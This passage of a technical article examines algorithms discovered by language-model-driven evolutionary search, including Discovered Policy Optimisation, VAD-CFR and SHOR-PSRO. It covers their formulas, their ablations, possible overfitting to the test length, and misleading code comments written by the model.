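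$$D = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\; z - 2\tanh(z/2)\big), & z = (r-1)A & \text{if } A \ge 0\\[2pt] \max\big(0,\; z - 0.6\tanh(z/0.6)\big), & z = A\log r & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

As in PPO, training maximises the average of $rA - D$. The table compares the resulting slopes, with PPO's $\epsilon$ at 0.2:

| Advantage $A$ | Ratio $r$ | Slope in PPO | Slope with the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
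| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.08 |
| −2 | 0.9 | −2 | −1.75 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.85 |

The first two rows show what Lu and colleagues call cautious optimism. PPO stops encouraging a good action once its probability has risen by 20%, while the new penalty only weakens the encouragement. The new penalty also gives less encouragement to an action with an advantage of 6 than to one with an advantage of 2, which makes sense if extreme advantages are often errors in the value estimate.

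The last row shows rollback. PPO stops lowering a bad action's probability once it has fallen by 20%, but does nothing if other updates lower it further. The new penalty pushes the probability back up, and for $A = -2$ the upward and downward pushes balance at about 70% of the old probability. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that currently look poor. On the robot task Ant, policies trained with either LPO or the formula stayed more random than PPO's throughout training.

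The heat map also had sharp spikes near $r = 1$. Adding these to the formula didn't improve it, so Lu and colleagues left them out as probable accidents of the network's design. The formula, which they named Discovered Policy Optimisation, matched LPO on the simulated robots without retuning. This supports their explanation, because the two features are enough to reproduce LPO's performance, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes. The penalty that o3-mini proposed for MinAtar has no rollback.

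### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Evolved code can be harder to explain than a small network. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* gives a detailed example from games with hidden information, such as poker. The aim is to find strategies with low exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

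Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) finds such strategies by playing a game against itself many times. An information set $I$ is a situation as one player sees it, for example that player's own cards and the bets so far. After iteration $t$, the regret $r^t(I,a)$ measures how much better action $a$ would have done than the player's current mix of actions, weighted by how likely chance and the other players are to bring about the situation. CFR adds up the regrets and then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals:

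$$R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^t(I,a) \qquad\quad \sigma^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{\max(R^T(I,a),\,0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R^T(I,b),\,0)}$$

Suppose a player folds, calls and raises equally often, and these actions are worth −2, 2 and 3. The average is 1, so the regrets are −3, 1 and 2. If this is the first iteration, the player will next call a third of the time, raise two thirds of the time and never fold. The strategy may keep changing from one iteration to the next, so CFR returns an average over all iterations. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, this average approaches an equilibrium.

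People have improved CFR mainly by changing how it adds up regrets and averages strategies. Tammelin (2014) introduced CFR+ in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*. It resets negative regret totals to zero and gives later iterations more weight in the average. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a hobbyist discovered CFR+, which later helped to solve limit Texas hold'em. In *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) designed variants that gradually discount old regrets, one of which beat CFR+ in every game they tested. The version called DCFR multiplies positive totals by $t^\alpha/(t^\alpha+1)$ and negative totals by $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$ at each iteration. *RL-CFR* (2024) uses $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0$, so negative totals halve at every iteration.

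### The search that produced VAD-CFR

Researchers at Google DeepMind started AlphaEvolve from CFR+ and let the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite three Python classes. The first adds up the regrets, the second turns them into a policy, and the third averages the policies. The fitness was the exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games, including versions of poker and Liar's Dice. The best program, Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR (VAD-CFR), had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games in a comparison with hand-designed variants.

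VAD-CFR makes several changes at once:

- It tracks volatility, a running average of the largest recent regrets, and forgets faster when volatility is high. At iteration 100 it keeps 99.9% of a positive total when volatility is zero and 99.0% when volatility is at its maximum.
- It multiplies each new positive regret by 1.1.
- It adds part of the newest regret a second time when it chooses a policy. This part shrinks as training goes on.
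- It raises positive totals to the power of 1.5 before turning them into probabilities, so totals of 4 and 1 give probabilities of 89% and 11% instead of 80% and 20%.
- It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average, which the researchers call a warm start. This is unrelated to starting a search from a known algorithm.

Many of these ideas existed before. VAD-CFR's discount exponents are 1.5 and −0.1 when volatility is zero, close to DCFR's 1.5 and 0. Tammelin's CFR+ had an optional delay of $d$ iterations, which gave iteration $t$ a weight of $\max(t-d,\,0)$.

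### What the ablations show

In the ablations, removing volatility tracking, the feature the algorithm is named after, hardly changed the results on the test games, but removing the 500-iteration delay made exploitability on them about 100 times higher.

The code suggests one reason why the delay matters so much. Let $m$ be the largest regret in an information set at iteration $t$, ignoring signs. Apart from a factor for how likely the player is to reach the situation, the policy's weight in the average is:

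$$t^{\,2+1.5v}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1+m/2}}{1+m^{1.5}}, \qquad v = \min(1,\; m/2)$$

Large regrets are most likely early on, when the policy is still poor, and they raise the exponent. With weights of $t^2$, iteration 100 would count 1/81 as much as iteration 900. With this formula, it counts about a quarter as much if the largest regret is 1 at iteration 100 and almost zero at iteration 900. The delay may therefore help partly because it removes a problem that the weighting creates. Removing both the delay and the variable exponent would test this. If the resulting algorithm did well, the delay would only be correcting for the weighting.

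An ablation's result also depends on what replaces the removed part. The replacement for VAD-CFR's adaptive discounting uses $\beta = 1.5$, which keeps 99.9% of a negative total at iteration 100, while DCFR keeps 50%. The result therefore can't show whether adaptive discounting is better than the standard hand-designed kind.

The researchers also distilled VAD-CFR into a simpler algorithm called WOP-CFR. Its exploitability was about six times as high as VAD-CFR's on the four training games used in the search, but about 24% lower on the test games. This looks like meta-overfitting, because the removed parts seem to have helped mostly on the training games. The gain on the test games is small next to the loss on the training games, so it is safer to conclude that those parts did not generalise than that removing them helps.

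### The delay and the length of the test

The delay lasts for exactly half of the 1,000 iterations used in the search, so it may have been fitted to that length. The researchers point out that the language model's prompt didn't include the length of the test. But the length affected every score, so evolution could still favour a delay that suited 1,000 iterations.

The paper doesn't settle the matter, because all its CFR results use 1,000 iterations. A run of 500 iterations or fewer would give VAD-CFR no average policy. The delay should matter less on much longer runs, because with weights of $t^2$, the first 500 iterations hold an eighth of the total weight in a run of 1,000 but only about 1/8,000 in a run of 10,000. A fixed delay is unlikely to do harm in such long runs, though VAD-CFR could also lose its advantage over algorithms without a delay.

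A useful test would compare no delay, a delay of 500 iterations and a delay of half the run, at several run lengths. It should also include DCFR with the same delays, since a delay is easy to add to any version of CFR. One RLDiscover program that relied on fixed step counts transferred poorly.

### SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO

The same project evolved parts of a second algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO keeps a population of policies for each player. At every iteration, it calculates how the policies perform against each other, chooses a mixture of them as opponents, and adds the best reply to that mixture. It uses another mixture to measure exploitability. AlphaEvolve evolved the rules for choosing both mixtures, starting from rules that weight all policies equally.

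The resulting algorithm, SHOR-PSRO, blends a cautious mixture based on regrets with one that strongly favours the most successful policies. The second mixture's share falls from 30% to 5% over 75 training iterations, while a bonus for rarely used policies shrinks.

The researchers tested SHOR-PSRO and another solver, PM-PSRO, on random games with three to five players and 20 to 100 actions, using 1,000 games for each set-up. Both reached lower exploitability than four established methods. PM-PSRO was slower for about the first five iterations but matched or overtook SHOR-PSRO by the middle of the run in the larger games.

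These tests are more informative about run length than the CFR tests, because each run lasted as many iterations as the game had actions. With 20 actions, SHOR-PSRO's blend had fallen only to 23% when the run ended, but the algorithm still beat the established methods. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on completing the schedule.

### Explanations written by the language model

Code from a language model comes with comments, descriptive names and sometimes a paragraph of reasoning, which make it much easier to follow than the raw program behind Lion. But the evaluator scores only what the code does, so a program can score well even if its comments are false. Half of the CFR prompts asked the model to explain the reason for a change and its expected effect before writing any code, so these explanations were predictions made without running the program.

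The published code contains several misleading explanations. For example, AOD-CFR, an algorithm from an earlier run of the same project, squares the positive totals before turning them into probabilities, and a comment calls this "CFR+ style". But CFR+ doesn't square them. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* explains that CFR+ selects actions just as ordinary CFR does and only resets negative totals to zero.

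Another comment describes VAD-CFR's policy as a projection of the regrets after the current iteration's update. The program has already added the newest regrets to the totals by then, and the line the comment describes adds part of them again. This amounts to guessing that the next iteration will bring similar regrets. Hand-designed predictive versions of CFR already used this idea, but a reader who relied on the comment could miss the connection. The code also stops one weighting factor from falling below 0.1, with a comment warning about weights of zero, but this has no effect because the factor is never less than 1.

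We can find these errors by reading the code closely, but testing a claim about why a part helps takes an experiment. The comments in SHOR-PSRO state that the rule for measuring exploitability "crucially" returns the strategy from its last internal step, not an average. An earlier version of *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* gave a similar reason for this design. In later ablations, however, scores improved when the researchers replaced this rule with the one used in training, which returns an average. This shows that returning the last strategy wasn't crucial, but it doesn't prove that averaging is better, because the two rules also differ in other settings.

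These cases all come from one project, so they don't show how often such explanations are wrong. A model's explanation is still useful as a list of things to test. It can include which line of the algorithm should matter and what should happen if that line is removed, which is enough to design an ablation.

### What people lose when they simplify

A simplified algorithm is easier to understand, but it is a new algorithm and needs its own tests. Discovered Policy Optimisation matched LPO's performance using two of its features, while most of the formulas derived from learned optimisers performed slightly worse than the originals. WOP-CFR did much worse than the algorithm it simplified on the games used in the search, and slightly better on others. Lion's published constants give it a shorter memory than the program that evolution found.

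Summarising an algorithm can change it by accident. An earlier version of the multi-agent paper included a shortened listing of VAD-CFR that gave the discount as $(t/(t+1))^\beta$ instead of $t^\beta/(t^\beta+1)$. With $\beta = -0.1$, the full program keeps 39% of a negative regret total at iteration 100. The shortened one would keep slightly more than 100%, increasing old negative regrets instead of discounting them, so anyone who implemented it would have tested a different algorithm.

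A part that seems useless may also matter on tasks that nobody has tried. Lu and colleagues dropped the spikes in LPO because the spikes made no difference in tests on simulated robots and a few small games. The opposite risk is keeping parts that helped only during the search, as seems to have happened with VAD-CFR. Researchers can guard against both risks by publishing the original program alongside the simplified one and comparing the two on tasks not used in the search or the simplification.
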